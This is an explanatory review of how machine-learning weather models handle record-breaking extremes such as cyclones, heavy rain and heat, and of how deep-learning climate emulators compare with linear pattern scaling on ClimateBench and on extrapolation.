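Rainfall in a reanalysis comes largely from the physics-based model, not from rain gauges, so an AI model trained on it also learns the physics-based model's mistakes. A network can also forecast negative rainfall, or drizzle on dry days. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) added limits that rule out impossible values, and rainfall forecasts improved substantially. The 2026 version of the ensemble uses the same limits, which ECMWF says reduce its false light rain.

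Heavy rain is harder to forecast. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines the five heaviest rainfalls from storms outside the tropics in its test years, 2020 to 2023. Each brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although the training data contained similar storms with up to 126 mm. The rarity of such storms and the blurring of forecasts, which is especially severe for rain, may each explain part of this error.

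### Strong cyclones left out of the training data

A storm stronger than any in the record is a harder test. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created this situation on purpose. They trained FourCastNet, an early global network, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 in five versions:

- with all the data
- without any moment when pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removes roughly the Category 3 to 5 cyclones and 25% of the data
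- with the same amount of data removed at random, but all strong cyclones kept
- without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only
- without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only.

They trained each version five times from different random weights, for 25 networks in total. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, which corresponds roughly to Category 5. Lower central pressure means a stronger storm. For each storm, they ran every network from 51 slightly different starting states.

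The networks trained on all the data or on randomly reduced data forecast the strengthening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. Forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones barely went below 980 hPa. When started from a storm already below 988 hPa, these networks forecast that it would weaken.

The problem did not show up in ordinary scores, because the version trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and cyclone tracks. Its training data also contained many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help. Winter storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing water, so the relationship between wind and pressure differs.

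FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones from one ocean basin, but with those from another, still forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms in the first basin. In the western Pacific, these networks matched the fully trained ones for three of 13 storms. FourCastNet can therefore apply what it learns about cyclones in one location to another, even though its inputs include information about where each storm is.

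### Why a network may level off

The analogue method averages past outcomes, so its forecast cannot exceed the largest of them. A neural network has no such strict limit, but its training data contain no examples beyond the record, so training does not correct a network whose forecasts level off there.

Squared error adds to this because it favours the average, which lies below the most extreme outcomes. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) connects the two effects mathematically. In its analysis, the underestimate grows roughly in proportion to how far an event exceeds the record. If the network is large enough, the rate depends on the error measure and the training data, not on the network's design.

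The cyclone experiment may exaggerate the effect. Sun and colleagues also removed the two time steps before each strong storm, so no tropical storm in the remaining data deepened past 988 hPa. A network that never deepens a tropical storm past that pressure fits those data perfectly. A natural record has no such sharp cutoff, because storms become gradually rarer with strength.

### The Dubai rainfall of April 2024

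Rainfall that breaks the record in one place may be ordinary elsewhere. In April 2024, the area around Dubai had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km square. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the five-day forecasts from GraphCast and AIFS both exceeded 50 mm. FuXi's five-day forecast reached only about 25 mm, but its one-day forecast reached 44 mm, so blurring probably accounts for much of its error.

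Sun and colleagues distinguish two explanations for the successes. The network may extrapolate from weaker storms near Dubai, or it may learn from similar storms in other regions where stronger rain had occurred, which they call translocation. To test these explanations, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data in which similar storms outside Dubai never brought more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. The rain forecast for Dubai then fell to just over 30 mm, while the forecast of the storm's winds and pressure remained good.

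This shows that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depends on rainfall elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the network cannot extrapolate, because the altered data lacked examples of heavy rain and also contained false examples, in which very moist storms brought only moderate rain. A network that learned from these would forecast too little rain anywhere.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested forecasts of many record-breaking events. They defined the records as the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, for each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica. In 2020, ERA5 values broke these records in 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind, though neighbouring cells often belong to the same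 event.

One study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES. Over all days, the AI models mostly had lower errors than HRES, except Pangu-Weather for temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in short-range forecasts. The results for 2018 were the same.

The AI models forecast too few records, and their temperature forecasts were too low in record heat and too high in record cold. The error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft cap. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

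### How the choice of cases and reference data affects the result

Evaluating forecasts only on days that turned out extreme makes even a perfect forecast of the average look poor. Suppose that the possible temperatures for a day follow a normal distribution with a mean of 35 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and that the record is 38 °C. Temperatures exceed the record 6.7% of the time and average 38.9 °C on those days, so a forecast of 35 °C is on average 3.9 °C too low. If the evaluator keeps only days above 39 °C, it is on average 4.7 °C too low. The average error grows with the margin by which days must exceed the record to be included.

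This explains part of the apparent cap, but not HRES's advantage. A single physics-based run drawn at random from the same distribution would also average 35 °C on the record days, and its random variation would increase its RMSE. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, attribute HRES's low error on records to its being a single run rather than an average. They also found that HRES was above the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of records. A random run would be above the mean about half the time, so HRES must have had additional information about these events or differed systematically from the ensemble in the same way as the reference data.

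Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis. This favored HRES, because they had chosen cases that were extreme in ERA5, and the same cases tended to be slightly less extreme in ECMWF's analysis. To check for such effects, they scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against ECMWF's analysis, and HRES still did better.

*Beyond the record* repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid with the same reference for every model. All three AI models had lower errors than HRES on heat and cold records 48 hours ahead when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the lowest errors when scored against ECMWF's analysis. HRES was better on observed wind records with either reference. The evidence for a structural problem in the AI models is therefore much weaker for temperature than for wind.

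*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrects forecasts from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi in the same way before comparing them. The AI forecasts often contained more information about extremes than HRES did. But the method fits the correction to the same data it uses to score the forecasts, so a correction made in real forecasting would improve them less.

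### AI ensembles on record events

Comparing ensembles is fairer because both kinds of model then forecast probabilities. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of near-ground temperature in 2022. They also corrected the physics-based ensemble with EMOS, the regression method that weather services use at stations. They checked the forecasts against ECMWF's analysis and defined a record as a value above the ERA5 maximum for 1979 to 2017. The table shows results for forecasts three days ahead, except in the last row, which covers forecasts 12 to 120 hours ahead.

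| | Physics-based, raw | Physics-based with EMOS | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in CRPS, all temperatures | baseline | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Reduction in Brier score, record heat | baseline | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Observed records ÷ forecast records | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | about 0.97 |
| Records above every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles had the best scores and forecast about the right number of records. The raw physics-based ensemble forecast too few, and EMOS overcorrected. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast 12 or 36 hours earlier. The AI ensembles, especially GenCast, gave substantial probability to values near the observed temperature.

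The result again depended on the reference data. ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis contained 622,799 and 795,818 record cases in 2022, but only 317,268 were in both. When scored against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 stations. Against these, WeatherNext 2 reduced the Brier score for records by 10% at a lead time of 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast by 7% and 16%. The station data provide the strongest evidence that the AI ensembles forecast record heat better.

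*Beyond the record* also covers cold, wind and events far beyond the record. It compares four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022, mainly using ERA5 as the reference. It uses a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the record, and lower scores are better. For forecasts 48 hours ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34% lower than ECMWF's for heat and 34 to 41% lower for cold. For wind, three of them scored 16 to 19% lower, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% higher.

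For heat, WeatherNext 2's advantage over the physics-based ensemble rose to 55–62% when the threshold was two standard deviations above the record. The standard deviation here measures how much the monthly maximum usually varies from year to year. Only 28 cases exceeded this threshold. The physics-based ensemble forecast such extremes about eight times too often, so much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

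These results contradict the general claim that AI models forecast records worse than physics-based models. They do not show that the networks extrapolate, because much of the success may come from translocation, as in Dubai. Each study also covers only one year.

### Cyclone tracks and wind speeds

For tropical cyclones, AI models forecast the track better than the strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones. They could score the tracks of 41 storms from 2025. WeatherNext 2 gave the observed positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of these storms, and GenCast did so for 78%.

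Both AI models underestimated the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The two models were trained first on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, and then on ECMWF's sharper analyses, but the second stage did not remove the bias.

*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but not rare tracks with a sudden turn, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

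A specialised model has since forecast cyclone strength much better. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which Google trained on global analyses and a database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made at least a day later. It can also produce an ensemble of 1,000 forecasts, which captures rare outcomes better than the usual 50. Its input data are far coarser than those of regional cyclone models, so a coarse grid does not explain why the general AI models make storms too weak.

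### Training on simulated extremes

If a neural network needs more examples of extreme weather, modellers can use physics-based climate models to simulate extremes that have not happened, but an ordinary simulation produces few of the rarest events. Rare-event sampling produces more by repeatedly stopping simulations that are heading towards ordinary weather and making slightly altered copies of those most likely to become extreme. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses a fast AI model to choose which simulations to copy, while the climate model still calculates the weather.

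In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used gradients, as in neural network training, to make small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until the forecast storm turned west towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data, but this would help only if the model that produces them is realistic for storms stronger than any it has had to reproduce.

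Another proposal is to build physical laws into the networks, or to combine networks with equations for the motion of air, as the hybrid model NeuralGCM does. In a real cyclone, the pull towards the low-pressure centre nearly balances the outward effects of the rotating wind and the Earth's rotation. In the cyclone experiment, FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not its training data included strong cyclones. The missing balance therefore cannot explain why only one version failed on Category 5 storms, and enforcing it might not help. Sun and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a network can extrapolate should have to prove it with extremes absent from the training data.

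## Climate projections: linear scaling and deep learning emulators

A climate projection for 2090 depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide (CO₂) and other pollution people emit before then, so planners want projections for many possible emission paths. Climate models are too expensive to run for all of them. Running one model five times for a single 250-year path would cost about $325,000 in cloud computing, according to *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024). Modelling centres therefore run only a few standard paths.

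A climate emulator is a statistical model trained on the output of a climate model. It takes an emission path and estimates the temperature or rainfall that the climate model would produce, in seconds instead of weeks. Researchers usually score an emulator against the climate model, not against observations, so an emulator with a perfect score would still repeat the climate model's errors.

### Linear pattern scaling

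Linear pattern scaling is probably the most widely used emulator. The version that Lütjens and colleagues tested consists of two regressions:

global warming = a + b × cumulative CO₂ emissions

local change = c + d × global warming

The constants c and d are different for each grid cell and each variable.

Suppose that a climate model warms the globe by 0.5 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂. In one grid cell, the local warming is 0.1, 1.4, 2.9 and 4.6 °C when global warming is 0, 1, 2 and 3 °C. The averages are 2.25 °C locally and 1.5 °C globally, so the slope is

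d = sum of (global − 1.5) × (local − 2.25) ÷ sum of (global − 1.5)² = 7.5 ÷ 5 = 1.5

and c is 2.25 − 1.5 × 1.5 = 0. If a new path emits 4,800 billion tonnes by 2090, global warming is 2.4 °C and the projection for this cell is 1.5 × 2.4 = 3.6 °C. Rainfall works the same way. With a slope of 0.05 mm per day for each degree, the cell would get 0.12 mm more rain per day.

Combining the two linear relationships gives a single one, here 0.75 °C of local warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂. The method therefore gives the same projection for any two emission paths with the same total CO₂, regardless of how quickly it is emitted or what else is emitted.

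### When linear scaling should fail

Sulphur dioxide from burning coal and oil forms aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight and cool some regions much more than others. If two emissions paths both reach 2 °C of global warming but only one keeps a thick haze over the example cell, linear scaling projects 3.0 °C of warming there for both. If the haze cools the cell by 0.5 °C, the projection for the hazy path is 0.5 °C too warm.

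The trend in regional rainfall can reverse as the world warms, for example when a rain belt moves towards a place and then past it. If a climate model gives rainfall changes of 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 mm per day at 0, 1, 2 and 3 °C of global warming, the best-fitting straight line gives only 0.17 mm per day at 2 °C, compared with the model's 0.3. At 4 °C the line gives 0.25 mm per day and is still rising, although the model's rainfall has already started to decrease by 3 °C.

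The third difficult case is an overshoot path, in which the world warms by, for example, 2 °C and then cools back to 1.5 °C as people remove CO₂ from the air. Linear scaling gives the same local climate at 1.5 °C on the way up and on the way down. But the ocean responds slowly, and regional climates may not return to their earlier state. Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari (2025) point out in *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* that rainfall also responds directly to CO₂ in the air. Global rainfall can therefore rise for a while as CO₂ falls, even though cooling reduces it in the long run.

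### The ClimateBench test

ClimateBench, a benchmark from 2022, lets researchers compare emulators on the same data. The data come from NorESM2-LM, a Norwegian climate model, and are averages of three runs for each emission path. The runs differ only in their starting conditions.

Emulators receive cumulative CO₂ emissions and yearly methane emissions for the whole world, and maps of sulphur dioxide and soot emissions. They predict yearly maps of four variables:

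- average temperature
- the difference between each day's highest and lowest temperature, averaged over the year
- average rainfall
- heavy rainfall, defined as the 90th percentile of daily totals.

The training data cover 753 simulated years. They include three simulations of the historical period (1850 to 2014), one with all emissions, one with greenhouse gases only and one with aerosols only. The rest are three future paths to 2100, called SSP1-2.6, SSP3-7.0 and SSP5-8.5. The last number in each name is roughly the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. The test uses the years 2080 to 2100 of a fourth path, SSP2-4.5, which lies between the lowest and highest training paths, so an emulator only has to interpolate.

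The deep learning entries included CNN-LSTM, a small network that takes in ten years of emissions at a time, and two transformers, Cli-ViT and ClimaX. ClimaX has 108 million parameters and was pretrained on other climate simulations. ClimateBench included linear scaling from the start, but that version used the test simulation's own global temperature as input. Later studies left linear scaling out of their comparisons and named deep networks the best emulators.

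To make the comparison fair, Lütjens and colleagues gave linear scaling only cumulative CO₂, which is less information than the networks had. The table shows the errors in the maps of average change for 2080 to 2100, divided by the size of the global average change. Lower values are better.

| Emulator | Parameters | Temperature | Daily temperature range | Rainfall | Heavy rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
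| Linear pattern scaling | 27,700 | 0.079 | 8.02 | 1.87 | 2.25 |
| ClimaX | 108 million | 0.085 | 6.69 | 2.19 | 2.68 |
| Cli-ViT | not available | 0.086 | 7.00 | 2.22 | 2.80 |
| CNN-LSTM | 365,000 | 0.107 | 9.92 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Random forest | 47,500 | 0.108 | 9.20 | 2.52 | 2.68 |

The rainfall errors exceed 1 because local increases and decreases partly cancel in the global average, which makes the divisor small.

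Linear scaling had the lowest error for three of the four variables. Its rainfall error was 12% below that of the best network. ClimaX was better for the fourth, the daily temperature range, which depends strongly on aerosols, and linear scaling did not take those as input.

The result is less one-sided on ClimateBench's other scores. One measures the error in the global average for each year, and another combines it with the map error. Across all 12 scores, linear scaling and ClimaX each did better on six. On the combined score for rainfall, linear scaling had a slightly larger error (3.20) than ClimaX (3.11) and CNN-LSTM (3.18).

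### How natural variation affects the ranking

Rainfall in a climate model varies from year to year and decade to decade even if emissions stay constant. Each run has its own wet and dry decades, which no emulator can predict from emissions. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. If the noise in each run is independent and has standard deviation σ, the average of N runs has noise of

σ ÷ √N

Suppose that emissions raise rainfall in one grid cell by 0.1 mm per day. The noise has a fast part, which is independent from year to year and has a standard deviation of 0.3 mm, and a slow part, which lasts for decades and has a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. For one run, the noise in a 21-year average is

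√(0.3² ÷ 21 + 0.1²) = 0.12 mm

Averaging over years removes most of the fast part but leaves the slow part almost unchanged. Averaging over runs reduces both.

| Runs averaged | Noise in a single year | Noise in a 21-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 mm | 0.12 mm |
| 3 | 0.18 mm | 0.07 mm |
| 6 | 0.13 mm | 0.05 mm |
| 50 | 0.04 mm | 0.02 mm |

With three runs, as in ClimateBench, the noise in the 21-year average is still 70% as large as the change. A flexible network can fit a wet decade as if emissions had caused it, then repeat the error on a new emissions path. Linear scaling fits a straight line, which cannot follow individual decades.

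The noise also affects the test data. The spread among ClimateBench's three test runs is 1.35 for rainfall, in the units of the table, so their average has noise of roughly 1.35 ÷ √3 = 0.8. Even an emulator that predicted the true response exactly would score about 0.8 instead of 0. That is about three times the gap of 0.26 between linear scaling and CNN-LSTM.

### The ranking with 50 runs

To measure the effect of noise, Lütjens and colleagues switched to MPI-ESM1.2-LR, a German climate model with 50 runs for each emissions path. They trained linear scaling and a CNN-LSTM on the average of n runs, for n from 1 to 50, and tested both against the average of all 50 runs for SSP2-4.5. For each n, they drew 20 random sets of runs and trained the network on each set 20 times from different starting weights.

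For rainfall, linear scaling was better with three runs, the two methods were about equal with six, and the network was better with more than six. With 50 runs, the network's map error was 0.0748 mm per day, compared with 0.0785 for linear scaling. For temperature, linear scaling was better at every number of runs tested. With 50 runs, its error was 0.099 °C, compared with 0.135 °C for the network.

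In at least one of the random sets of three runs, the network did better on rainfall, so three different runs from NorESM2-LM might have changed the ranking in ClimateBench too.

The network's advantage for rainfall is only 5%, and the comparison may have favoured it. Lütjens and colleagues ended its training when its error on the test path stopped improving, so the test years also served as a validation period. The network also received methane and aerosol emissions, which linear scaling did not use.

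The change in ranking follows from how prediction error splits into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains on average over many training sets, for example because a straight line cannot follow a curve. Variance measures how much the fitted model changes from one training set to another, and it shrinks as the training data become less noisy. Suppose linear scaling trained on n runs has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 ÷ n, while a network has no bias and a variance of 8 ÷ n. With three runs, linear scaling has the lower error (1.67 against 2.67). With six, both have an error of 1.33, and with 50 the network's error is much lower (0.16 against 1.04).

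Lütjens and colleagues found the same pattern in a simplified simulation, where an invented climate variable followed a curved response to emissions plus random fluctuations. The network began to outperform the straight line at about three runs. With two runs, most of its error came from variance, even though they had used a separate validation set and other precautions against overfitting. The network had filtered out the fast fluctuations but kept some of the slow ones.

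The real network gained much less from 50 runs than the example suggests, so most of its remaining error probably came from something other than noise.

### What newer emulators add

Linear scaling estimates only the average change. A farmer or an insurer may also need to know how much rainfall varies around that average, or how often heat and drought coincide. If 10% of months are hot and 10% are dry, an emulator that treats the two as independent predicts that 1% of months are both hot and dry. But if half of the hot months are dry, the correct share is 5%.

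In 2025, Bouabid and colleagues built a climate emulator that first uses linear scaling to turn global warming into a map of local warming. A diffusion network, which works similarly to GenCast, then uses the map to generate many possible months of temperature, rainfall, humidity and wind together.

The researchers trained a separate version of the emulator for each of three climate models, each with more than 40 runs. They used simulations without human emissions, simulations of the historical period, and the SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5 scenarios. They tested the emulator on SSP2-4.5 and SSP3-7.0, which both lie inside the training range, and do not expect it to work outside that range.

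In most regions, the distribution of emulated months was close to the climate model's. The correlations between variables also matched well in the simulations without human emissions. Values beyond the 99th percentile were mostly within 10% of the climate model's. The emulator was least accurate for rainfall, especially where a dry season alternates with a very wet one, and it made the rarest rainfall too heavy in many regions.

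Training on more runs does not prevent every kind of overfitting. When Bouabid and colleagues trained the emulator on all the historical runs, it gave the wrong humidity and wind speed for the central United States in a climate without human emissions, because it had learned an anomaly that the historical runs shared there. The error disappeared when they kept only one historical run.

Irvin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation*, report better yearly and monthly results on ClimateBench than pretrained networks and other generative models. Their emulator can produce ten-year, yearly or monthly averages directly, without simulating every step in between. They also trained a larger version on more than 33,000 simulated years from ten climate models.

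Linear scaling had a lower map error than ClimaX, a pretrained network, for three of the four variables, so beating ClimaX does not show that a model beats linear scaling. The ClimateBench test scenario also lies within the training range.

### Emission paths outside the training range

An emulator is most useful for paths that no climate model has simulated, and some of these will be outside the range of its training data. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) finds that a large share of studies of machine learning emulators do not test them outside that range.

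Linear scaling extrapolates in a straight line, so an error in the slope produces a projection error that grows with warming. If the true slope in the example is 1.4 instead of 1.5, the projection is 0.1 °C too high at 1 °C of global warming and 0.4 °C too high at 4 °C. A neural network's output has no fixed shape outside its training range, so it may continue the trend or level off, as some weather networks do for record-breaking storms.

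To test extrapolation, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained ClimaX and two smaller networks only on emissions and climate from 1850 to 2014, then evaluated them on the SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5 scenarios up to 2100 (*Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*). Temperature errors changed little, but rainfall errors rose by up to 8.44%.

This is not very reassuring, because the networks were inaccurate even on historical data, with errors between 0.8 and 1.1, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the best emulators. If a network has learned little about how emissions affect the climate, its accuracy can't fall much on a new path. ClimaX had the lowest errors of the three, but they also changed the most.

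A test of daily extremes gave a more encouraging result. Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026), in *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, trained a diffusion emulator in two stages:

1. They trained it on historical and future simulations from MPI-ESM1.2-LR, a coarse model that makes heavy rain too rare.
2. They trained it briefly on one historical run of a more detailed model, CESM-HR, for 1950 to 2015. This took 2,500 training steps, compared with about 100,000 in the first stage, and each step was smaller.

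They then compared the emulator with CESM-HR's simulations of 2080 to 2100 under a high-emission scenario, when the globe was more than 3 °C warmer than in the historical run. The table shows how much the heaviest daily rainfall of the year increases in the tropics.

| | Increase per degree of global warming | Increase at 3 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse model, MPI-ESM1.2-LR | 3% | 9% |
| Emulator after both stages | 7.7% | 23% |
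| Detailed model, CESM-HR | 6.6% | 20% |

The last column is the increase per degree multiplied by three. The second stage brought the emulator much closer to CESM-HR, although that stage contained no data from a warmer future.

This only partly tests extrapolation, because the first stage had included future simulations. It shows that a correction learned from the past can carry over to a warmer climate when the network has already been trained on another model's simulations of such a climate. The pattern of where rainfall extremes increase most still came largely from the coarse model, so any error in that pattern would remain. The emulator also sometimes produced implausibly large events, and its extremes in single grid cells could be up to 10% too high or too low.

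Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari repeated the second stage with ERA5, the reanalysis used to train most AI weather models. This version projects that the heaviest daily rainfall in the tropics will increase by 11.1% per degree. Observational estimates are about 6 to 10% for the whole globe, and one estimate for the tropics is 6 to 14%. The historical record is too noisy to show which is right.

Better emission paths for training could also reduce the need to extrapolate. In the standard paths, different kinds of emissions often rise and fall together, which makes it hard for an emulator to separate their effects. *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026) describes a way to design training paths. In a test with simple climate models rather than a full one, an emulator trained on one such path outperformed one trained on six standard paths.

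*ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), the successor to ClimateBench, includes extrapolation as a standard test. It is designed for any model that projects the climate, whether it uses physics, learning or both. In one set of tests, learned models have to predict a climate model's projections from its historical simulation alone, without the future simulations that helped the rainfall emulator. Other tests use past climates very different from today's, including the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago.

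ClimateBench v2.0 also reserves all observations after 2015 for testing, so projections can be compared with the real climate. Natural variation complicates this comparison too, because there is only one run of the real world. Watson-Parris and colleagues therefore consider agreement with observations from the decade since 2015 necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy projection.
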